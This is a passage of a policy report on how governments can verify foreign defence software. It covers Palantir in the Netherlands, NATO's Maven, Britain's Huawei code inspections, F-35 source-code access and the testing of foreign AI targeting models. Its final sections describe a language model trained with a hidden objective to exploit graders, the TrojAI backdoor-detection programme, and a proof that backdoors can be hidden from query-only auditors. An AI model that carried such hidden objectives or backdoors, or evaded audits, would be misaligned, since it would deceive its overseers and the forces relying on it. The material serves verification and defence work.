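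Swiss army staff evaluated Palantir's software before the army had bought any. The Swiss magazine *Republik* made their internal evaluation public in December 2025. The staff were concerned that the American authorities might gain access to Swiss data, and that the army would need Palantir's specialists on site to use the software.

The possibility of American access has attracted more attention. It follows from American law and the supplier's position, but the Swiss staff did not find that any access had taken place. The need for the supplier's specialists on site seems more important for verification. An army that cannot run a system without the supplier's people probably cannot tell whether they are explaining it properly. In a war, it would also depend on a foreign company keeping its employees in the country.

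Palantir replies that its customers control who can open their data and can run the software without Palantir's staff. The Dutch police's setup gives this claim some support. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir*, Van der Burg (2026), a state secretary at the interior ministry, wrote that the police use Palantir's software in an analysis environment called the Raffinaderij ("refinery") to fight serious organised crime and prevent attacks. A team of police employees manages the software entirely by itself, in the police's own data centres, and shares no data with the supplier.

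So a customer can run the product alone, at least in one well-defined environment. The Swiss could still be right about an army, which has to connect many more sensors and move the system with its troops. A customer might also need a lot of help in the first year but manage alone after several. Palantir's general statement and the Swiss evaluation could therefore both be correct.

The police case also shows that the presence of vendor staff has little to do with verification. The police's own team does all the management, which goes further than Boswijk's safeguards require. Yet when Six Dijkstra and colleagues complained that supervisors had no access to the source code, they named the police as well as the defence ministry.

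### NATO's Maven system

NATO's Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's military operations, uses Maven Smart System NATO. NCIA, the agency that bought the system, also runs many of NATO's networks. The system received its security accreditation in June 2026, which permits NATO staff to use it with classified information on the network that the accreditation covers.

An accreditation goes further than a rule about who may log in. Authorities normally grant one after reviewing a system's security documents and security test results, and they formally accept any remaining risk. People outside the supplier have therefore examined how the system is protected. They were checking whether it would keep NATO's secrets, so the accreditation is not evidence that Maven's recommendations are sound.

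The Dutch safeguards do not automatically apply at NATO, because Boswijk described rules for his own ministry's network. The distinction between domestic staff and vendor staff also doesn't fully fit NATO. A Dutch officer posted to a NATO headquarters is still employed by the Dutch state and may use Maven every day. But NATO is the buyer, so any right to examine the system belongs to NATO, and the officer might notice strange results for months without being entitled to investigate the cause.

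This matters even to a country that stops buying from Palantir. In July 2026 the Dutch MP Dassen proposed ending all Dutch use of the company's products within two years, including use through NATO. His *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) points out that Maven lets the weapon systems of different countries work together. If the Netherlands replaced its national software but stayed connected to its allies, a Dutch commander could still receive a Maven-generated position for a launcher and would be responsible for deciding whether to fire at it.

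Domestic staff can check some of this without access to the software. They could take the launchers that Maven reported over a month, pick out those in areas that Dutch drones had also filmed, and count how many were actually there. They would not learn why Maven's false reports occurred, and Dutch drones may have filmed too few places to find launchers that Maven missed.

### Replacing Palantir

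The Dutch government's main answer to its dependence on Palantir is to stop using the software. Under the two-track policy in Boswijk's letter, the ministry keeps Palantir's products while it develops a European system. It expects the basic version to be working by mid-2028 and would then phase out the remaining Palantir installations. Officials are still designing the technical building blocks and assessing how mature the European products are. A special integration unit, which the ministry has yet to set up, would later install the new system, test it and bring it into service.

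MPs have pressed the government for a firmer plan. In October Jagtenberg proposed a motion asking it to agree a timeline with the European defence industry for an alternative to Palantir within two years. Jagtenberg (2026), in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s*, argued that Dutch and European companies already have the relevant expertise. Kathmann and Bolhuis (2026), in *De afhankelijkheid van Palantir bij Defensie*, asked whether the government had a concrete plan for phasing out the company and how the ministry uses Palantir's Gotham and Foundry products.

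Boswijk sent his reply, *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Kathmann en Bolhuis* (Boswijk, 2026), on 26 October and discussed the replacement with MPs in committee the next day. According to Monterie, he told them that no single product would replace Palantir. He had suppliers in mind for parts of the alternative, but combining the parts into a working system would take time. He now expected to have the alternative before the end of 2028, and could not say whether it would perform better than Palantir's. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands aims to replace Palantir with sovereign military AI system by 2028* (2026) reports that the ministry has set no date for ending the relationship altogether.

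Assembling a system from several suppliers makes verification harder in some ways and easier in others. Domestic staff would have to examine more companies' products, and faults often arise where one product passes data to another. If one supplier's detector reports a score out of 100 and another's planning tool takes a number between 0 and 1, each could pass its own tests and the combination would still fail. But the ministry could replace one bad component and keep the rest. The integration unit's staff would also test the whole system as part of their job, and Boswijk did not mention anyone doing this for the software in use today.

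Meanwhile the ministry may be considering more American software. On 27 October, Dassen (2026) asked in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft 'gevaarlijke' grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'* whether the ministry had long been running a pilot to investigate buying Maven and, if so, why parliament had not been told. The questions followed an article published earlier that month by the investigative outlet Follow the Money on Palantir's hold over European infrastructure. On 17 November the justice minister, writing also for Boswijk, announced in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over het FTM-artikel* (2026) that the answer would be late. A pilot would not necessarily contradict the replacement policy, since the ministry might want Maven only for working with NATO. It would be a good time for Dutch staff to test the product, because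 the ministry could still decide not to buy it.

The day before that announcement, two MPs asked similar questions about Anduril, an American company that makes drones and military software. They asked where the ministry uses Anduril's products and whether it plans to use them on a larger scale (Jagtenberg and Boujdaini, 2026, *Het artikel 'Na Palantir gaat Defensie opnieuw in zee'*). Dutch ministers normally have three weeks to answer written questions, so an answer is due by 7 December. A full answer would give MPs the kind of inventory they never got for Palantir, but they would still need to ask who checks the listed products.

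The government wants to end what it calls high-risk strategic dependencies. Van der Burg explained that dependence on a technology stops counting as one when the government no longer rates the risk of a supply disruption as high. By this standard, the ministry could solve its problem by finding a second supplier that is unlikely to cut it off, without learning anything about what either supplier's software does. The government does not discuss individual cases in public.

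Other European countries are also looking for alternatives to Palantir, at different speeds. Dassen had already urged the Dutch government in May to follow Germany's example. That earlier motion, *Motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026), describes the German armed forces as having chosen a European alternative over Palantir. The newsletter thewaldbrief, in *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, reports that French intelligence services have picked Argonos, a platform from the French company ChapsVision, to replace Palantir's Gotham, and expects their German counterparts to follow. It also sees signs that Artemis, a long-delayed French military programme, may produce a credible rival. Spain seems to be in less of a hurry. Its government signed a €16.5 million contract with Palantir in 2023, and Euronews (2026) found little or no large-scale public opposition there.

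Boswijk has discussed a joint system with his German and French counterparts and invited both to the Netherlands. Officials are also talking to Britain and Norway. France and Germany have their own joint plan to develop an alternative, which has raised worries in Berlin that Germany would replace its dependence on an American supplier with dependence on a French one.

A French supplier is less exposed to American law than Palantir, and France and Germany have more ways to settle a dispute within the European Union. But a French company also has to obey its own government, wants to sell its product, and has trade secrets to protect. To learn how its launcher detector behaves in fog, German staff would need the same access to the software as they would have needed from Palantir. Germany would have more leverage to get that access if it asked before committing to the product.

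## Inspecting foreign source code

If the Dutch MPs who complained about Palantir got their way and a supplier gave the ministry's staff its source code, the staff would receive millions of lines of it. Before they could conclude anything about the installed software, they would have to check whether the code was complete and whether the supplier had built the installed program from it.

Governments and suppliers rarely publish the results of foreign source code inspections. The best-documented case is Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which inspects the Chinese company's telecoms equipment under the supervision of a board of officials and executives. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* and its 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions describe the centre's methods and findings.

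### The centre in Banbury

The centre opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and paid for it, as Capacity Media's *try harder disappointed uk cyber security report tells huawei* explains, so its workers were vendor staff. But they had to hold Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of Britain's intelligence services need. The vetting typically took six months, and colleagues escorted new recruits until they passed. Three recruits failed in 2017 and one in 2018, and all four had to leave. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020.

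Several rules limited Huawei's influence over the evaluation centre's staff, whom it paid. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ had the final say on which products they examined, sponsored their clearances and reviewed their technical competence every year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, took over these tasks when it opened in 2016. GCHQ led the appointment of the senior managers. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the evaluation centre. GCHQ chaired the board at first, and the head of the NCSC did so later. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms companies. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered, but it did not assess the quality of the technical work.

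Huawei's ownership of the centre still caused problems. The centre's director ran it under a letter of authority from Huawei, and in December 2020 the letter expired before Huawei had issued a new one. The HCSEC Oversight Board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of products that year. The trade sanctions that the United States imposed on Huawei in 2019 also applied to the centre. Its staff had difficulty buying testing tools, and the centre had to move to a separate company that was not under sanctions. The board was satisfied each year that the staff could work independently, and their findings about Huawei were harsh enough to make that believable.

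### Getting all the code

Besides the code that the supplier's own developers wrote, inspectors need the outside components, the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) and the scripts that put the pieces together. Without these, they may be unable to build the program, and they cannot inspect the missing parts.

The Banbury staff ran into this problem in 2011, when they first tried to match Huawei's source code to its equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei agreed to provide all the code. It finished resending the code in 2017, and the staff found that every new package contained more code than before.

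For about six years, Huawei chose which code the inspectors at Banbury read, so a function it left out could have been running in British networks without their having seen it. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, and choosing code by feature may have seemed a sensible way to avoid sending irrelevant files.

A list of files does not show whether something is missing. Inspectors can check for missing files by building the program on a machine with no connection to the supplier, because a missing file will usually stop the build. This check will not find code that the program downloads later, or code that a chip's manufacturer has stored inside the chip.

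### Rebuilding the program

The inspectors then compare the program they built with the one on the operational machines. If the two match exactly, the inspectors have proved binary equivalence. Often the programs don't match even when the supplier is honest, because some compilers write the date and time into the program and some arrange its parts differently from one run to the next.

To deal with this, the inspectors can build the program twice to see which differences their own tools produce. They then have to explain every remaining difference between their version and the installed one. If thirty-nine of forty differences are dates, they still need to know what the fortieth does. The board accepted programs that were equivalent in this sense but not identical.

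Huawei's products were very hard to rebuild from source code. The centre's staff found build machines full of leftovers from earlier work, compilers that gave different results from the same input, and components that had the same version number but different contents. By mid-2018 they could repeatably build one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

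By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, its staff had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. Huawei promised to make this verification possible for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted the improvement would last, because Huawei's engineers had achieved it through a special project for Britain without changing how they normally built software.

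The lack of a reproducible build was the most serious limit on the centre's early work. Staff could read the source code, but they could not be sure that their findings applied to the equipment in the network. The installed version might lack faults they had found or contain others they had never seen.

Binary equivalence does not show that the code is safe. If a developer writes a backdoor into the source code, a faithful rebuild will contain it too. A doctored compiler can also insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the program's source code, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture. Inspectors who rebuild a program with a supplier's doctored compiler would reproduce the backdoor and get a perfect match.

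### Searching the code

No team can read a large program closely from beginning to end. The F-35 fighter had about eight million lines of onboard code in 2009. At 200 lines an hour, one inspector would need 40,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read them all once. Inspectors therefore use software to scan the whole program for suspicious patterns and then read selected parts themselves.

Some of the simplest patterns concern memory. Suppose a program has set aside 64 bytes for an incoming message and somebody sends 200. An unsafe copying function writes all 200, overwriting whatever is stored next to those 64 bytes, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. A safe function takes the size of the space as an extra input and writes no more than fits.

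Huawei's own rules required developers to use the safe functions. In 2018 the centre's staff examined the program on a 4G base station circuit board that handled messages from untrusted sources. The HCSEC Oversight Board published the number of places where the program called each kind of function.

| What the function does | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
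| Copies a block of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copies text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Assembles formatted text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call isn't always a security hole, since the developer may have checked the length of the message a few lines earlier. Inspectors can use the counts to decide where to look and to judge how well the developers follow their own rules.

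The staff also found definitions in the source code that made safe functions unsafe. Some made the compiler replace a call to a safe function with a call to the unsafe version, ignoring the size limit. Others kept the safe function but gave it the size of the message as the size of the available space, so its check could never fail. Anyone who read only the calls would think the code was safe. The board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". Counting calls in the compiled program reveals the unsafe functions in the first case, because the compiler has already made the substitution.

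Scanning tools can also miss flaws because developers can switch off individual warnings. The centre's staff found that Huawei's developers had done so inappropriately. Inspectors should therefore run their own tools with every warning switched on, even though this will produce many false alarms to sort through.

Tools can also compare outside components with public lists of known flaws, but this works badly if developers have copied and altered the components. An early version of the base station's software contained 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies. Huawei reduced these to six complete and 17 partial copies in a later version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

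Inspectors can learn a lot by choosing what to check on the spot. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing components and some evidence that its developers followed it. The NCSC's experts then picked OpenSSL themselves and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of it, some with known flaws.

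People need to read the code because scanning tools do not take into account what the program is for. Suppose the launcher detector contains a function that ignores every vehicle inside a certain square on the map. A scanner would report no fault, since the function only compares coordinates, whereas a person would ask who chooses the square. The function might have an innocent purpose, such as stopping the software from flagging the army's own launchers, but somebody could also use it to hide an enemy's.

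Reviewers usually concentrate on the code that handles logins, updates and messages from outside, because attackers are most likely to reach it. Someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could put it in code that reviewers check less closely.

### Attacking the running system

Some faults appear only when the software runs with other equipment. The centre's staff examined products individually and also built copies of the operators' networks to test combinations of products. A typical attack sends the system malformed messages until something crashes, or tries the manufacturer's default passwords.

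The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018. The problems included default passwords, weak encryption and memory errors in code that anyone on the public network could reach. These basic mistakes were in products that Huawei had already tested.

Testers can prove that a fault exists by attacking the software successfully, but if their attacks fail, they may just not have thought of the right one. They are very unlikely to trigger a backdoor that only one particular message activates. Faults can also depend on the software's settings. Huawei tested some software in the exact configuration that an operator planned to use, which made it more reliable in that configuration, but the board warned that this could mask faults that would appear when the settings changed.

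### Reporting faults and checking repairs

A supplier cannot repair a fault until inspectors report it, but anyone who knows about the fault can exploit it until it is repaired. From 2012 the centre reported its findings to GCHQ (later the NCSC), the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the full details of a fault of national significance, and it did so in 2019. That year, Ernst & Young's auditors found that Huawei had received three reports before the centre formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned minor faults, and the centre changed its system to stop this happening again.

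A repair can also introduce a new problem. In 2019 the centre's staff found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment that ordinary network users could reach. Huawei supplied a patch on time, but its developers had added a command that switched off the product's secondary defences. An inspector who checked only that the original flaws were fixed would have missed the new weakness.

Each repair and each later release therefore needs its own inspection. Customised versions multiply the work. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because Britain's four mobile operators did not all use the same one.

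### How much assurance Britain got

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board still judged that the centre was meeting its obligation to provide assurance about the risks. A year later, the board said it could give only limited assurance. It cited the missing link between source code and installed programs, and Huawei's use of outside software that would soon lose its normal support. The board repeated this conclusion in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 it reported good progress on individual faults but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

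The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not the Chinese state, had caused the defects. This judgement covers only the faults the staff found, so it cannot rule out a backdoor they missed. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognise, because a deliberate flaw can look like another careless mistake.

The NCSC argued that the critical findings showed the arrangement was working, which seems right as far as detection goes. It also said that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects. In an emergency, officials could have used that knowledge to tell Huawei how to repair the equipment.

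Finding faults did not make Huawei change how it worked. The centre's staff described many of the build problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected, and found them again in 2018. Huawei then promised to spend two billion dollars over five years to improve its engineering, but by the end of 2019 the NCSC had not seen a credible plan for the money. Inspectors can only report a supplier's failings, so the buyer also has to be willing to stop buying the product.

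In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it was concerned that new American sanctions would make it harder for the NCSC and the centre to provide enough assurance about them. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the government had published no further edition of the watchdog's report since 2021, although the centre continued its work. Without a newer edition, a member of parliament who wanted to know whether binary equivalence had lasted would have had to ask a minister.

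### Applying the Huawei experience to defence

A defence ministry could use the same methods on a targeting platform and should expect many of the same difficulties. The staffing figures are a useful guide to how many people it would need. In 2019, nearly 40 vetted people completed 42 product evaluations, all for one supplier whose products they already knew well. A ministry with three or four suppliers would need a larger team or a much shorter list of products.

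British security officials had to approve the Banbury building for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it for storing the company's source code. A defence supplier would probably make similar demands to protect its trade secrets. The ministry would insist that the supplier's representatives never see its operational data, so the two sides might need separate rooms and networks.

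The centre's staff looked for security faults in telecoms equipment. They didn't have to judge how accurately an AI model identifies targets. A missile-launcher detector could pass every inspection described here and still perform badly because of its model weights.

Britain also had a strong bargaining position because Huawei wanted to sell to British operators and needed to overcome suspicion of Chinese equipment. An American defence supplier starts with more trust and may need its government's permission to share anything. Britain has previously bought American aircraft, including a batch of Chinook helicopters, without adequate access to their software. Even a country that helps pay for an aircraft's development may not get its source code.

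### The F-35 partners and the source code

Eight countries helped finance the F-35, which Lockheed Martin builds for the American armed forces and their allies. Britain wanted to be able to maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American involvement. *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes* (Wolf, 2009) reports that Britain threatened to cancel plans to buy as many as 138 F-35s if it could not. Britain and the United States reached an agreement on sharing technology in 2006.

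In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, said that no partner would get the source code. The partners were Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway (Defense Industry Daily, *F-35 JSF Program*). The refusal also covered countries that planned to buy finished aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Eglin as Software Central*).

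A few weeks later, the British defence ministry said that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving enough for "operational sovereignty" (Reuters, *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*). This statement and Schreiber's refusal could both be true, because the ministry was referring to data and he was referring to source code. A member of parliament who heard only the ministry's statement could easily have thought that British staff would be able to inspect the software.

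### What the partners' laboratories can verify

The partners got help with reprogramming, which here means preparing the data that the aircraft's software uses. Britain and Australia, for example, share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where their own personnel work alongside Americans. Norway and Italy share another.

The most important product of this work is the mission data file, which the ground crew loads before a flight. It describes the radars that the aircraft might meet. When the F-35 picks up a radar signal, its software identifies the likely source by comparing features such as frequency and pulse timing with these descriptions. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that the software also uses the data to plan a route on which enemy air defences are less likely to detect the aircraft.

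A laboratory team can test a new file by loading it into a copy of the aircraft's electronics and playing simulated radar signals. If the team has added a new air-defence radar to the file, it can check whether the software recognises that radar, how weak a signal it can recognise, and whether it confuses the radar with a civilian one. These tests check how the data and the code behave together.

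But the team sees only how the software responds to the signals it plays, so it cannot find out whether the software contains a function that those signals never activate. It also has to trust that the aircraft runs the same version of the software as the laboratory, and that the test equipment reports the results accurately.

The testing location further limits the partners' independence. The US Air Force runs a complex that programs and tests mission data for other F-35 users, who pay for all of it. In a description quoted by TWZ, the Air Force lists 11 countries and says that American policy does not allow them to conduct independent tests outside the continental United States. Their staff can do careful work at the complex, but the American authorities control access to it. The defence writer Bill Sweetman, also quoted by TWZ, says Britain had asked for its own reprogramming laboratory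 and the United States finally refused in 2009.

Israel negotiated better terms for its F-35s. TWZ reports that it is the only country that can operate the jets outside the American logistics network, install its own software on them, and do major maintenance independently. These rights do not mean that Israeli engineers have read the American code that runs alongside their own.

A ministry that owns and controls all the data in a vendor-operated system is in much the same position as the F-35 partners. It can choose the inputs and test the outputs, which is valuable, but it does not know what else the program can do.

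Partners also rely on the Americans for news about the code's development. In September 2026 the British had not seen that year's American report on F-35 production and modernisation, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). The Pentagon had blocked the annual report's publication for the first time in two decades.

### The "kill switch" dispute

In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers discussed whether the United States could disable its allies' F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had no indication that this was possible. Two days later the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. On 8 March Lockheed Martin sent journalists an email citing the Belgian and Swiss statements. Lockheed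 Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* gives 18 March as the date on which the Pentagon's F-35 office declared that the aircraft had no kill switch.

These denials were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Lockheed Martin, which knows the software, referred journalists to two customers who are not known to have its source code. The customers may have based their confidence on tests, contracts or briefings from the Americans, but they published nothing that outsiders could check. Only the Pentagon's statement came from people who could have looked at the code, and they had an obvious reason to reassure buyers.

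TWZ found no evidence to support the rumour that the F-35 has a dedicated function for disabling it. Adding one would be risky for the Americans, because an enemy who discovered it might be able to use it against American aircraft. If a customer found it, future sales would suffer badly.

A partner that wanted to settle the question would need the complete source code for every computer on the aircraft. It would have to rebuild the programs, check that they match the installed versions, and trace every route by which an outside signal could reach the engine, flight controls or weapons. It would also have to open the electronics, but TWZ reports that many of these units are sealed for export-control reasons and have to be returned to designated facilities for maintenance. The inspectors would then have to check the changes in each software update.

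They would also need to agree on what counts as a kill switch. Suppose an aircraft's software won't start if it hasn't contacted a server for 30 days. Its developers might call this a licence check and could honestly deny having built a kill switch, but whoever ran the server could still ground the aircraft by shutting the server off.

The United States may not need a hidden function to weaken the F-35s it has sold abroad. In Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn said that the Americans could not take control of an F-35 remotely. But she thought that foreign F-35s would soon be in trouble if Washington cut off maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks. Without software updates, the jets could still fly, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

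Ukrainian forces suddenly faced a restriction of this kind in October 2026. According to Kauffmann (2026), in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, equipment using SpaceX's military satellite service began losing its connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk suggested that the American military controlled such limits, while Trump denied ordering them. Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, treats the episode as a warning to F-35 buyers. The comparison is imperfect because a satellite service depends constantly on its operator and an aircraft does not. But the Ukrainians learned of the limit only when their equipment stopped working, and public statements left them unsure who had imposed it.

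An air force can measure this sort of dependence without seeing any source code. If its agreements allow, it could disconnect a few F-35s from the American networks for a month, give them no new parts or data, and record what stops working and when. The results would help it decide how many spare parts to store and which services to replace first. The test would not reveal a hidden command that nobody sent during that month.

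## Testing an AI model from a foreign supplier

Given enough time, inspectors of Huawei's equipment could follow a message through the source code and work out what the equipment would do with it. Inspectors of the launcher detector cannot do the same with an image, because the code only multiplies the numbers that make up a video frame by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this many times. The same code could detect launchers, cows or tumours, depending on which weights it loads.

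In ordinary code, a rule to ignore all vehicles in part of the map takes up a few lines that a reviewer can read, but training can spread such a rule over millions of weights. Domestic staff therefore have to run the model to find out what it does, and how much they learn depends on what the supplier lets them see.

### What each kind of access adds

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks sending queries to several versions of a model and can see the probabilities behind its answers, but they accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they spend months on the audit, read samples of the training and testing logs, see part of the training data and interview staff. Level 3 lasts several years and gives auditors access to all the weights and training data. Level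 4 adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and is meant to provide the level of confidence that states need before they rely on an arms-control treaty.

They estimate very roughly that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable straight away.

For a ministry with a foreign supplier, the most important difference between the levels is how much auditors rely on the company's honesty. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That is enough to test whether the detector works in fog, but a ministry that suspects its supplier of planting a backdoor needs at least level 3.

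The levels describe audits of whole companies, so a ministry's situation may not match any one level exactly. A ministry that runs the model on its own machines may hold the weights without having interviewed a developer.

| Access | What domestic staff can establish | Place in the assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the model is wrong on inputs they choose | Level 1 |
| Confidence scores and logs | How close each decision was, whether the scores are reliable, and how the supplier ran its own tests | Scores at level 1, samples of logs at level 2 |
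| Weights | Which exact version they are testing, what happens inside it, and how it responds to further training | Some access to internals at level 2, all weights at level 3 |
| Training data and staff | Where a behaviour came from and what the developers knew about it | Interviews and part of the data at level 2, all data at level 3 |

Staff can use confidence scores to explain an error. Suppose the detector flags only objects that score above 0.8, and it misses a launcher. If the launcher scored 0.79, a slightly lower threshold would have caught it, but a score of 0.02 suggests a deeper problem. Staff who see only the flags cannot tell which happened.

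Staff can learn even more from a model's training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to behave in ways it had learned that automated graders reward, even if users would not want it to. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

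The successful teams did it by finding the few training documents that described the graders' preferences. Marks and colleagues caution that this may have made the task unrealistically easy, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions. But a ministry could search a supplier's data in much the same way, for instance for images of launchers labelled as lorries. The supplier may not have kept good enough records for this. Lugo and Davis found that the American defence department's main guidance for buying software includes little on managing training data or tracing how a model was developed.

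### Test conditions and secret data

A test campaign starts with a list of the conditions in which the armed forces will use the system. For the launcher detector, the list would cover the drones' cameras and usual altitude, the terrain, the seasons, the enemy's vehicles and decoys, and weak radio links that degrade the video. The brigades that will use the detector, not the supplier, should write the list.

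Staff then need material for which they know the right answers. For the detector, they can get it by filming launchers and similar-looking lorries parked on a training area. It is much harder to mark the output of software that assesses an opponent's intentions or recommends a plan. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that governments hide their preferences and mislead each other, and that nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. They screened almost 80,000 records for research on evaluating AI in foreign policy, in which they include the use of force, and found only 12 papers.

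One suggestion is to divide the work into small tasks that testers can evaluate, and to have people combine the results. Domestic staff can check whether a planning tool calculated a convoy's travel time correctly, identified a bridge that was too weak, and listed the intelligence it used, but they cannot prove that it chose the best plan.

The test material has to stay secret. Pozniak and Sania warn that test items can leak into training data, and a good score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, faced a similar problem in TrojAI, a programme for detecting backdoors in AI models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams submitted their detection programs as self-contained packages, which government testers ran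 on models the teams had never seen. The hidden models were important because teams easily tuned their programs too closely to the practice models.

A ministry can run the supplier's detector on an isolated machine and tell the supplier the scores without handing over the test clips. This doesn't work if the supplier hosts the model, because the ministry then has to send every clip to the supplier's servers. It should assume that clips used this way are no longer secret.

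### Measuring errors in each condition

Suppose the staff film 100 launchers in each of five conditions, and the detector finds 99 in clear daylight, 98 in rain, 97 in snow, 96 at dusk and 60 in fog. Its overall rate is 90 per cent, but a unit in a foggy valley would miss about four launchers in ten. The figure for fog is also imprecise, because with only 100 launchers filmed, the true rate could plausibly lie between 50 and 69 per cent. Staff who need a better estimate would need to film more launchers in fog.

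Testers also have to count false alarms, using data with a realistic ratio of targets to other objects. If a region has 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, a detector that finds nine of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lorries will produce 109 flags, 100 of them wrong. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries, about 99 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right.

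Testers can find out what the detector relies on by changing one thing at a time. They take a clip in which it finds the launcher and add blur, lower the resolution, or replace the forest track under the vehicle with a car park. If the detector no longer finds the launcher in the car park, it has probably learned to associate launchers with forest tracks. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. An enemy who discovers a shortcut may be able to exploit it like a deliberate backdoor.

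Models can also misclassify an image after tiny changes that a person would hardly notice. Testers who have the model's weights can calculate which changes have the most effect, while those who can only query the model have to search by trial and error. Staff can test a language model that summarises intelligence by swapping the names of two countries in a report. If the assessment becomes milder whenever the supplier's home country is the one misbehaving, the model may be biased, and the staff have reason to investigate.

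### Testing operators and software together

Whether a good detector improves a unit's results depends partly on how operators use it. Suppose operators working alone find 85 of every 100 launchers and the detector finds 90. If the operators keep searching as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, together they will find 98 or 99. If they look only at what the detector flags, they will find at most 90.

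The ministry can run an exercise to measure how well operators catch the software's mistakes. Two similar groups of operators review the same recordings under the same time limit, one with the software and one without. Testers also insert false alerts into the software's output and count how many the operators reject. The operators should be about as tired and hurried as they would be in a real operation. If they approve 15 of 20 planted errors, the ministry cannot rely on human approval as a check on the software.

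### How much a clean test proves

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a test with no failures. This upper bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show at this confidence level that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, staff need 2,995 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 trials in total.

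The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one drone flight do not count as 3,000 trials, since they show the same few vehicles in the same light.

Suppose that a certain marking on a vehicle's roof makes the detector ignore the vehicle, and that one input in ten million contains this marking. The chance that 2,995 random trials include the marking is about 0.03 per cent. Staff would need about 30 million trials for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once.

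More trials would not fully solve the problem, because the calculation assumes that inputs in service will resemble those in the test. This assumption is reasonable for fog if the staff have sampled the weather properly. But an enemy who knew about the marking would paint it on every launcher, so a failure that almost never occurred in testing would occur with every launcher.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

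Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest developer can hide some backdoors from any feasible test. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

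One of their proofs applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It shows that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, which cryptographers widely accept. It covers only auditors who are limited to sending queries, so someone who examines the weights might still notice the backdoor.

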